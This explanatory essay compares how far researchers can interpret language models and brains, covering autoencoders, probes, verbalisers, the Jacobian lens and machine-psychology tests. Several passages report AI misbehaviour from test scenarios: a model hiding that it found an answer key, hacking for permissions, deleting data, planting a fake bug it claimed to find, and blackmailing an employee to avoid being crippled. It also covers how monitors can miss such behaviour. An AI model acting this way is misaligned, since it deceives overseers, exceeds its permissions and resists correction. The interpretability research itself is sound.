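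At first this seemed to work very well. In 2023 Anthropic extracted thousands of features from a 512-unit layer of a tiny model, and people could interpret most of them. In 2024 it extracted up to 34 million from a version of Claude, including the one for the bridge. If the list of features were complete and accurate, a developer could look up which concepts a model was using, or check whether a feature for deception was active.

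Researchers have since found several problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists features that never activate, features that duplicate others, and features that split. When researchers give the autoencoder more features, one that seemed to stand for a single concept often splits into several narrower ones, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding more.

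The penalty also causes a related problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents a poodle with two directions at right angles, "dog" and "curly", each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction has a penalty of 2λ. One with a single "poodle" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the poodle equally well with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the "poodle" feature, and the "dog" feature may not activate for poodles. A researcher who relied on the "dog" feature to detect dogs would then miss them.

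The features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same part of a Llama model, from different random starting points, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared autoencoder features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. The probes were better at detecting harmful requests, especially unfamiliar ones, possibly because an autoencoder's features leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct. The team decided to put less work into autoencoders.

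Williams and colleagues think some of these disappointments come from the mistaken assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without arguing about which level is the real one, and the most useful level depends on what they want to know. Their view is a sensible answer to splitting, because "dog" and "poodle" can both be good categories. It is less helpful when two autoencoders disagree only because they started from different random numbers, or when a much simpler method works better.

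### How many experiments would it take?

In 2026 the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argued, in The Transmitter's *Trading places*, that AI researchers who borrow the tools of neuroscience also inherit its problems. He first criticises the search for circuits, the small parts of a network that drive a particular behaviour. He writes that, in the worst case, completely understanding a network's circuits takes a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

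One way to find the smallest group of neurons that is enough for some behaviour is to test every possible group. With *n* neurons there are 2ⁿ groups. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, that is about 8 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of groups alone doesn't prove the search is infeasible, because a clever method can sometimes ignore most of the options, as route planners do with roads.

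*An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) argued that no method can always find the smallest sufficient group of neurons quickly, even with a complete wiring diagram. Ramaswamy took problems for which computer scientists have never found a fast general method and showed how to turn each one into a neural circuit, so that a fast way to find the group would also solve the original problem quickly. He concludes that some circuits require exponentially many experiments unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Strictly, if P does not equal NP, that rules out only methods whose workload grows like a fixed power of the number of neurons, but this is still a serious limit.

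Researchers usually can't run even one experiment for each neuron in a brain. Ramaswamy notes that most animals have more neurons than seconds to live. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds. Researchers who study a model can run thousands of copies at once, so this limit hardly applies to them, but they too would soon fall behind if the number of experiments needed grew exponentially.

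Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for simple layered networks, which are also a component of language models. Finding a small circuit that reproduces the network's answer to a single input is hard in the worst case, and finding one that works for every input is harder. These problems remain hard even when the network is shallow, and many of them have no fast method that always gets close to the best answer. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reach the same conclusion about cognitive systems in general, even for a researcher who has overcome every practical obstacle.

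Brains are also harder to understand because their neurons form loops. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows that working out whether a circuit with loops will ever activate its output belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. A circuit of *n* on-off neurons can pass through as many as 2ⁿ states before it repeats one. Without loops, the question is easy to answer by running the network once. A language model has no loops while it computes a token, although it feeds each token back in when it writes a long answer.

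All these proofs concern the worst case, and answering an easier question is often enough. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for a circuit that is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest, and for one neuron that the circuit needs. Both are easy to find by starting with the whole network and deleting neurons one at a time until the behaviour stops. The network just before the last deletion is sufficient, and the last neuron deleted is one that it needs. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method for finding circuits in language models succeeds because it does something similar. Its circuits may contain many neurons that do nothing.

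Some real circuits are also much easier to find than the worst case. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, worked with a simulation of the fly neurons that control walking, in which earlier researchers had found a circuit of 148 neurons that was sufficient for walking. All but three were input and motor neurons that the search had to keep. Mahdavi and colleagues removed neurons in large batches. If the simulated fly could still walk, they discarded the whole batch, and if it couldn't, they split the batch and tried again. In five out of seven attempts they got down to 148 neurons, after between 66 and 97 tests. This method works well when only a few neurons matter, and less well when two neurons can stand in for each other, since the behaviour stops only if both are removed. The result also applies to the simulation, which may differ from a real fly.

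Work on artificial networks has progressed too. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it compares in the model, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that networks trained to be modular had circuits that were sparser and faster to find. Neither result contradicts the proofs, because neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are unusually easy cases, because different methods for finding circuits often give different results.

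Even a successful search may not give a unique answer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can find several circuits for the same behaviour in a language model, depending on how they do the analysis. Mahdavi and colleagues found alternative circuits in their fly when they allowed its walking to get slightly worse. So "the circuit for walking", like "the Donkey Kong transistor", may be a misleading phrase.

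### Interventions and summaries that mislead

Gershman's second warning is about interventions. If changing some neurons changes a behaviour, researchers usually conclude that those neurons are responsible for it. That conclusion can be wrong even with perfect control.

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are". Unit A is 1 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, but nothing in the model uses it. Unit B can push the model towards "are", but it stays at 0 in all normal sentences. The model relies on a third unit, C. A researcher suspects that the pattern "A and B together" encodes whether the subject is plural, and copies that pattern from a plural sentence into a singular one. In the plural sentence, A is 1 and B is 0, which amounts to half of the pattern, so the researcher sets both units to 0.5 in the singular sentence. This activates B, and the model writes "are".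 The experiment has created a route that the model never uses in normal sentences, although the result looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores plurals.

According to Gershman, researchers can also change a model's output in specific ways by altering weights outside the part that their methods identified. So fixing a fault is weaker evidence about its cause than it seems.

Researchers can make the same mistake with brains. Stimulating cells with light may put them in a state that they never reach naturally, just as the researcher did with unit B. Silencing cells can also mislead, because other parts of the brain may take over. Ramaswamy mentions experiments in which animals performed a simple movement without their motor cortex, and detected objects with their whiskers without the area of cortex that specialises in whiskers. Neuroscientists had thought those areas were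 crucial. It is easier to check whether a state occurs naturally in a model, because researchers can run a million normal sentences and see that B is never active, provided they think to look.

Gershman's third warning is about summaries. Both fields reduce the activity of thousands of units to a few patterns that account for most of the variation. If a researcher does this with recordings of a model reading English, the summary leaves out a pattern that separates English from French, because that pattern hardly varies in those recordings. The summary then works well for English but fails when the model reads French. Adolfi and colleagues think their results help explain such failures, because matching a network on a fixed list of inputs is easier than matching it on all possible inputs.

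This is probably a bigger problem for neuroscience, because animals can do so little while researchers record from their brains. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with the chip, which they recorded only as it started up. With a language model, researchers can test a summary on as many French sentences as they like. But they have to think of trying French first, and nobody can list every kind of text a model will be given.

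### Do neuroscientists know more about brains?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later admitted that it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell this story in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of AI. They go much further than Nanda, claiming that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than AI researchers know about their models.

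Their main example of good interpretability work is a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Transluce had used an AI system to write short English descriptions of what activates each unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that made mistakes about 9.8 and 9.11. When the researchers asked the Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it chose 9.11. Some of the most active units had descriptions that mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. These associations could explain the error, because verse 9.11 comes after verse 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model gave the right answer.

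Yudkowsky applauded, but he also thought that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program. He is right that AI researchers are far from understanding models as engineers understand programs. But the claim was about brains, so a fairer comparison is with a neuroscientist trying to correct a pupil who thinks that 4.125 is larger than 4.7. No neuroscientist can look inside the pupil's head, find the idea causing the mistake and switch it off. A teacher can work out what the idea is, but only by asking more questions. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that reading a mind is very different from understanding it in detail or knowing how to change it. For this one question, Transluce seems to have read some of the model's thinking and changed some of it.

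The Transluce explanation could still be wrong, because suppressing the units may have fixed the answer for some other reason, as in the example of "is" and "are". The explanation also has to account for why the same model got a very similar question right in a plainer format.

Neuroscientists are ahead on other kinds of question. They know that Parkinson's disease kills cells in the substantia nigra, a small area deep in the brain that supplies dopamine, and that the drug L-DOPA helps because it raises dopamine. Gershman uses this drug to show what makes an explanation causal. L-DOPA can also cause headaches, so headaches might help predict which patients will improve, but curing the headaches would not change the improvement. The dopamine explanation applies to millions of patients, including those whose brains nobody has examined.

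Brains have more stable parts than artificial networks do. The substantia nigra is in the same place and does much the same job in everyone, and in many other species. The visual cortex is at the back of the head because genes set up most of the long-range wiring before birth. After a stroke, people tend to recover by using tissue close to the damage. But if a developer retrains an artificial network from a different random start, a function may end up in completely different units. Some people with a background in neuroscience conclude that brains are easier to understand as whole systems, even though each neuron is much harder to study. They add that a frightened person with electrodes in their brain probably couldn't learn to move the fear to another part of the brain, whereas training might cause that kind of shift in a network.

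This is the best argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, but it has limits. As Jonas and Kording stress, knowing where something happens is only a first step towards knowing how, and specialists still disagree about how to divide up the brain. Artificial networks also have fixed wiring, but training changes the strengths of the connections, so fixed wiring doesn't guarantee fixed functions. Some parts do recur in different language models, such as induction heads, which predict that if one word followed another earlier in the text, it will do so again. And neuroscientists rely on similarities between brains because they can't have identical ones, whereas every copy of a model is the same.

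The claim seems right about anatomy and some diseases, but wrong about why an individual gave a particular answer. Vigji thinks the answer should be the same for brains and language models. Researchers can find internal states in both that track things in the world, and can sometimes change behaviour by changing those states, but they can't explain the outcome as precisely as a mechanic can explain why turning a key starts an engine.

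Even where neuroscience is ahead, its lead may be weak evidence of which system is harder to understand, because the field is much older and has had far more money, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede. Anatomists were drawing neurons in the nineteenth century. Barez and colleagues trace some work on what artificial networks learn back to the 1980s and earlier, but modern efforts began around 2014 with networks that process images, and researchers started describing circuits in language models around 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much money. They still think the slow progress suggests that models are hard to understand, and they may be right. But progress may also be slow because the models that researchers study are often out of date within a year, whereas neuroscientists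 have been able to study the same organ for more than a century.

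## How much can be read from a model's activations, and how much from a brain?

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model, but researchers can often work out what it is representing at a given point in a text. They record its activations and turn them into a score, a list of words or a sentence. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call it decoding. In both fields, producing a reading is much easier than showing that it is right.

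### Probes

A probe tests for one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as cats. The researcher runs the model on texts that are about cats and texts that aren't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activations for cat texts) − (average activations for other texts)

A new text's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. If v is (0.8, 0, 0.35), a text with activations (1, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.94 and a text with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first text is probably about cats.

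The probe has to work on texts it wasn't built from. With 10,000 activations and only 500 texts, a trained probe can almost always separate any two groups of texts perfectly, even groups chosen by coin toss. The new texts should also be of different kinds from the original ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a guide to these tools, a model may have separate directions for cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor. A probe built from stories about pets might miss the other two.

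Even a probe that is always right shows only that the activations contain the information. In the earlier example of "is" and "are", unit A was 1 whenever the subject was plural, but nothing in the model used it. A probe would find unit A and score 100 per cent, and the researcher would still not know how the model chooses the verb. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to find many kinds of information in activations, and they warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

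Probes also become less reliable if developers train against them. If training penalises activations in the "cat" direction, but the model still needs information about cats to do well, training may move the concept to another direction. The probe would then wrongly indicate that the model no longer represents cats.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

Unlike a probe, which detects only what it was built to detect, an activation verbaliser can reveal things nobody asked about. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and writes a description of them. Researchers train it by rewarding correct statements about things they already know, such as what text the other model was processing or what hidden instructions it had. They then use it where they don't know the answer.

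Anthropic did this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on tests of the model. According to Astral Codex Ten, Mythos found the answer key to its test while exploring the computer it ran on. The verbaliser described a plan to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious", and Mythos then did so.

The match with behaviour supports the reading, but not very strongly. A language model that could tell only that another model had found an answer key might write the same story, since many people who found one would have the same thought. A better test would use something the verbaliser can't guess. For example, researchers could tell a model to think of either Norway or Peru, take the activations from a later sentence that is the same in both cases, and check whether the descriptions name the right country. Passing would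 still not show that the verbaliser can recognise a kind of misbehaviour that was absent from its training. The verbaliser is also often a copy of the model it describes, which is a drawback if the worry is that the model hides things.

Natural language autoencoders add a way to check a text explanation of an activation without already knowing the right answer. Each one is a pair of language models, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. If the verbaliser writes a plausible story unrelated to the activation, the reconstructor should fail.

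Reconstruction tests the description as a whole, not each statement in it. Suppose a description reads "The model is reading Python code, has noticed an error and is worried about the user." If the code and the error are enough to rebuild nearly all of the activation, the verbaliser can add a false claim about worry with almost no effect on the reconstruction. A researcher could delete that clause and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Even if it does, the two models may be using "worried" to mean something else, because the description only has to work between them.

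*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that descriptions can contain false claims and can depend on which layer the researcher examines, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. The best evidence for the method comes from a test with a known answer, in which Kantamneni and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Agents with these autoencoders did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The descriptions therefore seem useful as leads for an investigator to check.

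### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool for finding which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, either now or later. The tool doesn't need a second language model.

A small change to one activation in a middle layer changes the activations in the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with an entry for every pair of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

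J = average of ∂(last-layer activations at this or a later token) / ∂(activations at this layer)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then by the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for words. Suppose a layer had only two activations. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "web", while raising the second adds nothing to "spider" and 1 to "web". If the activations are (3, 1), "spider" scores 6 and "web" scores 4, so "spider" comes top of the list. (The real calculation also rescales the numbers.)

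The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on one context. Astral Codex Ten notes that the concept "enemy" makes the word "France" more likely in a British speech about the Napoleonic Wars, but not in most other texts. Averaging can also hide a pattern that raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average is then zero, so the lens doesn't detect it.

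*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the lens as a straight-line approximation to the rest of the network, and concludes that it mainly captures predictions about a few concepts over a short stretch of text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens is biased towards "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow in a consistent way as they spread through the network. A concept missing from the list may therefore still be in the model.

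The lens often gives the right answer in tests where that answer is already known. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing down any steps. At the top of the lens's list, 21 appeared first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49, which is the order in which a person would work them out.

### Swapping one concept for another

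The words in the lens could still reflect the model's processing without affecting it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of an activation that lay along two words' directions and left everything else unchanged. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

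Over 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, a swap of this kind produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked because the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8".

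Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the best-known swap. The researchers asked a model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time changed the same pattern in its activations from "France" to "China". The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. This shows that different parts of the network used the same pattern, but it doesn't test for an unspoken thought, because the prompts name France. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and only 76 worked, or 101 at double strength. Countries did best and number words worst, so the France example is a favourable case.

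The study takes its name from the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that such a swap "remains a dream for neuroscientists". In the same collection, Nanda reports that he has replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public, though he isn't convinced by all the finer details. The replication matters because most of the original experiments used models whose internals only Anthropic can access.

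### What is in the other 93 per cent?

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for whatever can be built by adding up a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, they took the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and found the 16 word directions that best accounted for what was left. The part in the J-space held a median of only 6–7 per cent of the concept's variance.

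Variance is proportional to the square of length, so the J-space part's 6.5% share of the variance understates its length. If the whole pattern has length 1, the part inside J-space has length √0.065, or about 0.25, and the part outside has length √0.935, or about 0.97.

When the model has to name something, its answer depends mostly on the small J-space part of its activations. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two items put the new one among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the other parts. They had scaled all the changes to the same size, so they changed the J-space part about four times as much, relative to its natural strength, as the rest. The comparison therefore shows how much effect each part has for its size. A further test gives more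 convincing evidence. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, so that the new concept couldn't get back into it, swapping the other 93 per cent had no effect.

The rest also carries information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

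The same split appeared when the model had to keep lines of text to a certain width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, across a range of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell to almost zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. So the J-space seems to hold what the model can talk about and reason with in new ways, while much of its routine skill lies elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that someone who monitors only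 the J-space could miss a harmful habit that training has made routine.

The 93 per cent is only a rough measure of what the model can't put into words. The lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a concept like "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text to hijack a model), which takes at least two tokens. A lens with directions for more phrases might capture some of the 93 per cent. The lens also shows little but noise in the first third of the layers, and nobody knows whether there is nothing to read there or the lens can't read it.

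### The right word in the wrong role

A reading can include the correct concept and still mislead. "Fake" appeared in the lens when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, when Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario that was actually a test, and when Opus 4.6, having failed to find a bug in some software, was about to plant one and claim it had found it. In the first two cases the model had noticed somebody else's deception, and in the third it was planning its own. The lens lists concepts but doesn't show how they relate, so an alarm triggered by "fake" would go off the same way in all three cases.

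The Mythos system card gives an even clearer example, from cases in which the model tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for active features, and found some that they labelled as security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking the first two made the model more aggressive. Those features had apparently been part of thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The labels may well have been accurate, but it would have been wrong to infer from them that the features caused the risky behaviour.

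Emotion vectors raise the same problem. Researchers make them much as they make probes, by averaging activations from texts that involve an emotion such as fear or joy. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude found emails revealing that an employee who planned to cripple it was having an affair. The "desperation" reading rose as the deadline approached, and Claude blackmailed the employee. Blackmail became more likely when the researchers strengthened the desperation vector, and Claude was more likely to accept the plan when they strengthened the calm one.

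These interventions are good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, which a probe alone couldn't show. They don't show that Claude feels desperate, and it isn't clear whose desperation the vector represents. Astral Codex Ten says models seem to have different vectors for their own emotions and for other people's. But Gurnee and colleagues, who include the lead author of Anthropic's emotion study, summarise it as finding that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or Claude. If so, the vector could be active simply because Claude is reading an email from a desperate person.

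Positive emotions can also lead to bad behaviour. The Mythos system card reports that they tended to make the model more likely to misbehave, for example by deleting important data, perhaps because it was too pleased with its plan to consider the consequences.

### Decoding language, pictures and speech from brains

Brain decoders work from far poorer recordings, and they usually have to be trained separately for each person. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, published in 2023 by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues, describes a decoder for language. Three people each spent 16 hours in an MRI scanner listening to stories. For each person, the team trained a model to predict how the brain would respond to a series of words. To decode a new story, the software used a language model to generate possible next words and kept the ones whose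 predicted response best matched the scan.

The decoder's output captures the gist rather than the wording. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't even started learning to drive. Exact words would be hard to recover, because the blood response that MRI measures rises and falls over about ten seconds, during which a speaker can say more than 20 words. Decoders trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance. People could also make the decoder do significantly worse by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story. In 2025 Tang and Huth reported a way to adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning.

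Researchers have made similar progress in decoding pictures from brain scans. *MindEye2* (Scotti and colleagues, 2024) used MRI scans of people who each spent up to 40 hours looking at thousands of photographs. The software was trained on scans from seven people and then adapted to another. With all 40 hours of the new person's scans, it could pick out the photograph they had seen from 300 candidates about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent with one hour. It also generated pictures that closely resembled the originals.

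The most accurate results come from electrodes inside the brain. In 2024 Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. They implanted 256 electrodes in the area that controls the muscles used for speaking. After half an hour of training, the decoder got 99.6 per cent of his words right from a vocabulary of 50. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words and another 1.4 hours of training, it got about 90 per cent right, and it later stayed at about 97.5 per cent for months. The decoder reads what he is trying to say aloud, which is much easier to decode than a private thought. He could also tell the researchers whether the sentence on the screen was the one he meant.

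By comparison, the Jacobian lens uses 1,000 snippets of 128 tokens each, and Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten were enough to outperform two older lenses. Once computed, the lens works on every copy of that model. A different model needs its own lens, as a different person needs their own decoder, but running ten snippets through a model is much quicker than scanning a person for 16 hours. Reading a model with the lens is also harder than decoding speech, because the lens is used to find steps that the model never writes down, and the model's own reports aren't a reliable check on the reading.

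### When the decoder supplies the meaning

Good decoders know a lot about what people are likely to say or see. Many combine that knowledge with the recording according to Bayes' rule:

P(sentence given recording) ∝ P(recording given sentence) × P(sentence)

If a brain recording fits "I fed the frog" ten times better than "I fed the dog", but the language model assigns the dog sentence a hundred times the probability, the decoder will score the dog sentence ten times higher. The result is plausible but contradicts the evidence from the brain. This usually helps a man who wants to talk to his family, because most of what people say is ordinary. It is a serious problem for anyone looking for an unusual thought, such as a model's secret plan, because the decoder will tend to replace it with something more common.

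Tang and colleagues guarded against this by comparing their results with text that the language model had produced without any brain data. Research on reconstructing images showed the need for such checks. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Kamitani and colleagues re-examined some impressive methods and found that the test photographs closely resembled ones used in training. The software could identify the rough category, and the image generator could then fill in a convincing picture. The software did badly on kinds of photographs that it hadn't seen in training.

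Tools for reading models can fail in the same way. The tuned lens, an older relative of the Jacobian lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from its middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a question that the model answers by going from "colour" to "Mars" to "red". The Jacobian lens showed those steps in order. The tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the network, as if the model had already reached the answer. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than a simpler lens only because it adds a fixed set of numbers to every reading, whatever the activations are.

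Verbalisers are probably more prone to this problem than any lens, because they use a whole language model to turn the activation into a description. Researchers can test a verbaliser by giving it the wrong activation and seeing whether its description changes, much as neuroscientists can give a decoder the scan from a different story. Researchers can also change the activation inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes to fit the new description, which neuroscientists can't yet do with a sentence in someone's head.

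## Do psychological tests work better on people or on models?

Most people who study language models work as a psychologist does with a volunteer. They ask questions and try to infer from the answers what kind of system would give them, without ever looking at activations. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should do this systematically and treat models as participants in psychology experiments.

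Their reasons are mostly practical. Users deal with a model's behaviour, which is often too complex for anyone to predict from weights and activations. A question-and-answer experiment is about as easy to run on a huge model as on a small one, and outsiders can run it on commercial models whose weights they can't see. It can also reveal more than a benchmark, which mainly counts right answers. Psychologists try to write questions that people who think differently will answer differently, like the second decimal question, which separates the pupil who ignores the point from the one who reads the digits on either side of it as two separate numbers.

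A psychological test question is designed so that a model with a certain ability should answer one way and a model without it another way. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that inferring ability from the answer can be wrong either way. A model may give the expected answer for some other reason, so the experiment needs a control that rules this out. And a model that gives the wrong answer may still have the ability, just as people who make a mistake in a sum can usually add. For example, Llama had trouble comparing 9.8 and 9.11 but got the same question right in a plainer format.

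### Cheap subjects, sensitive to wording

Models are convenient test subjects because they cost little, don't get bored, and normally start each new conversation with no memory of the last one. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, 2023) put 419 questionnaire items to each model in 1,250 different ways, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. At five seconds an item, a person would need about 727 hours and would probably start repeating earlier answers to finish. The researchers also asked every item separately, so that no answer could affect another. With people, psychologists can only shuffle the items and hope that order effects average out.

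However, models react to details that few people would notice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier research on models' moral views and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' answers. They concluded that the earlier findings no longer held.

Suppose a model has no preference between two options in a dilemma, but picks whichever comes last 80 per cent of the time. If researchers always list "save five people" last, the model will appear to strongly favour saving more people. If they list it first in half of the runs, the model will pick it 20 per cent of the time in those runs and 80 per cent in the rest. The average is 50 per cent, as it should be for a model with no preference. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the answers and testing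 many versions of each question.

They also want researchers to write new questions. Many studies copy a famous experiment word for word, although the experiment and articles about it were probably in the model's training data. GPT-3 made some of the same reasoning errors as people, but in several studies these errors had largely disappeared from later models. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the later models may reason better or that the tests may have leaked into their training data. A test with new names, numbers and events could help distinguish between these explanations.

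New wording makes it harder to compare models with people who took the original test. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* instead gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, and separately checked for order and label biases. When a model declined to choose, the researchers sent a standard message asking it to pick one of the options. It is probably safest to write new questions and give them to new people as well, but this loses much of the saving in time and money.

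Details like these matter to anyone who wants to repeat a study, and so does the exact version of the model. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), published in Nature Human Behaviour in June, describes its checklist as based on consensus and intended to make such research more transparent, reproducible and ethically accountable. A checklist can't fix a bad test, but it can help readers notice when a striking result came from a single wording tried on a single day.

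### A preference for doing nothing

A well-known result in machine psychology depends heavily on wording. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models answered more altruistically than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually preferred to do nothing, and more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from inaction.

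A second study, with 490 people, found the same preference. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice even when the physical act was the same. People did not have this tendency. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, both biases remained strong in the models when the researchers used more realistic dilemmas.

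Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *OMIT the Action* that the paired part of this evidence came from only 13 scenarios and a few families of models. They tested eight models on 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model is asked whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model is asked whether to stop him. A model that favors putting the deer down should answer "yes" and then "no", while one that favors leaving it alone should answer "no" and then "yes". Two noes suggest that the model prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer.

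The share of double noes ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the smaller of two Gemma models. Within each family, the larger model gave fewer double noes than the smaller one: 30 per cent against 55 for Gemma, 11 against 49 for Llama, and 17 against 27 for Qwen. These rates are for hard cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which AI personas with different moral theories disagreed. The average was about 30 per cent on the chosen scenarios and 17 per cent on a random selection from the whole pool. Another 23 per cent of Gemini's answers were double yeses, which makes its low share of double noes less impressive.

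The double noes are also ambiguous because "no" means doing nothing in both versions of the deer question. A model biased toward the word "no" therefore gets the same score as one biased toward inaction. Cheung and colleagues had found a bias toward "no" in most of their models. A third version could ask whether to let the friend go ahead, so that "yes" would mean doing nothing.

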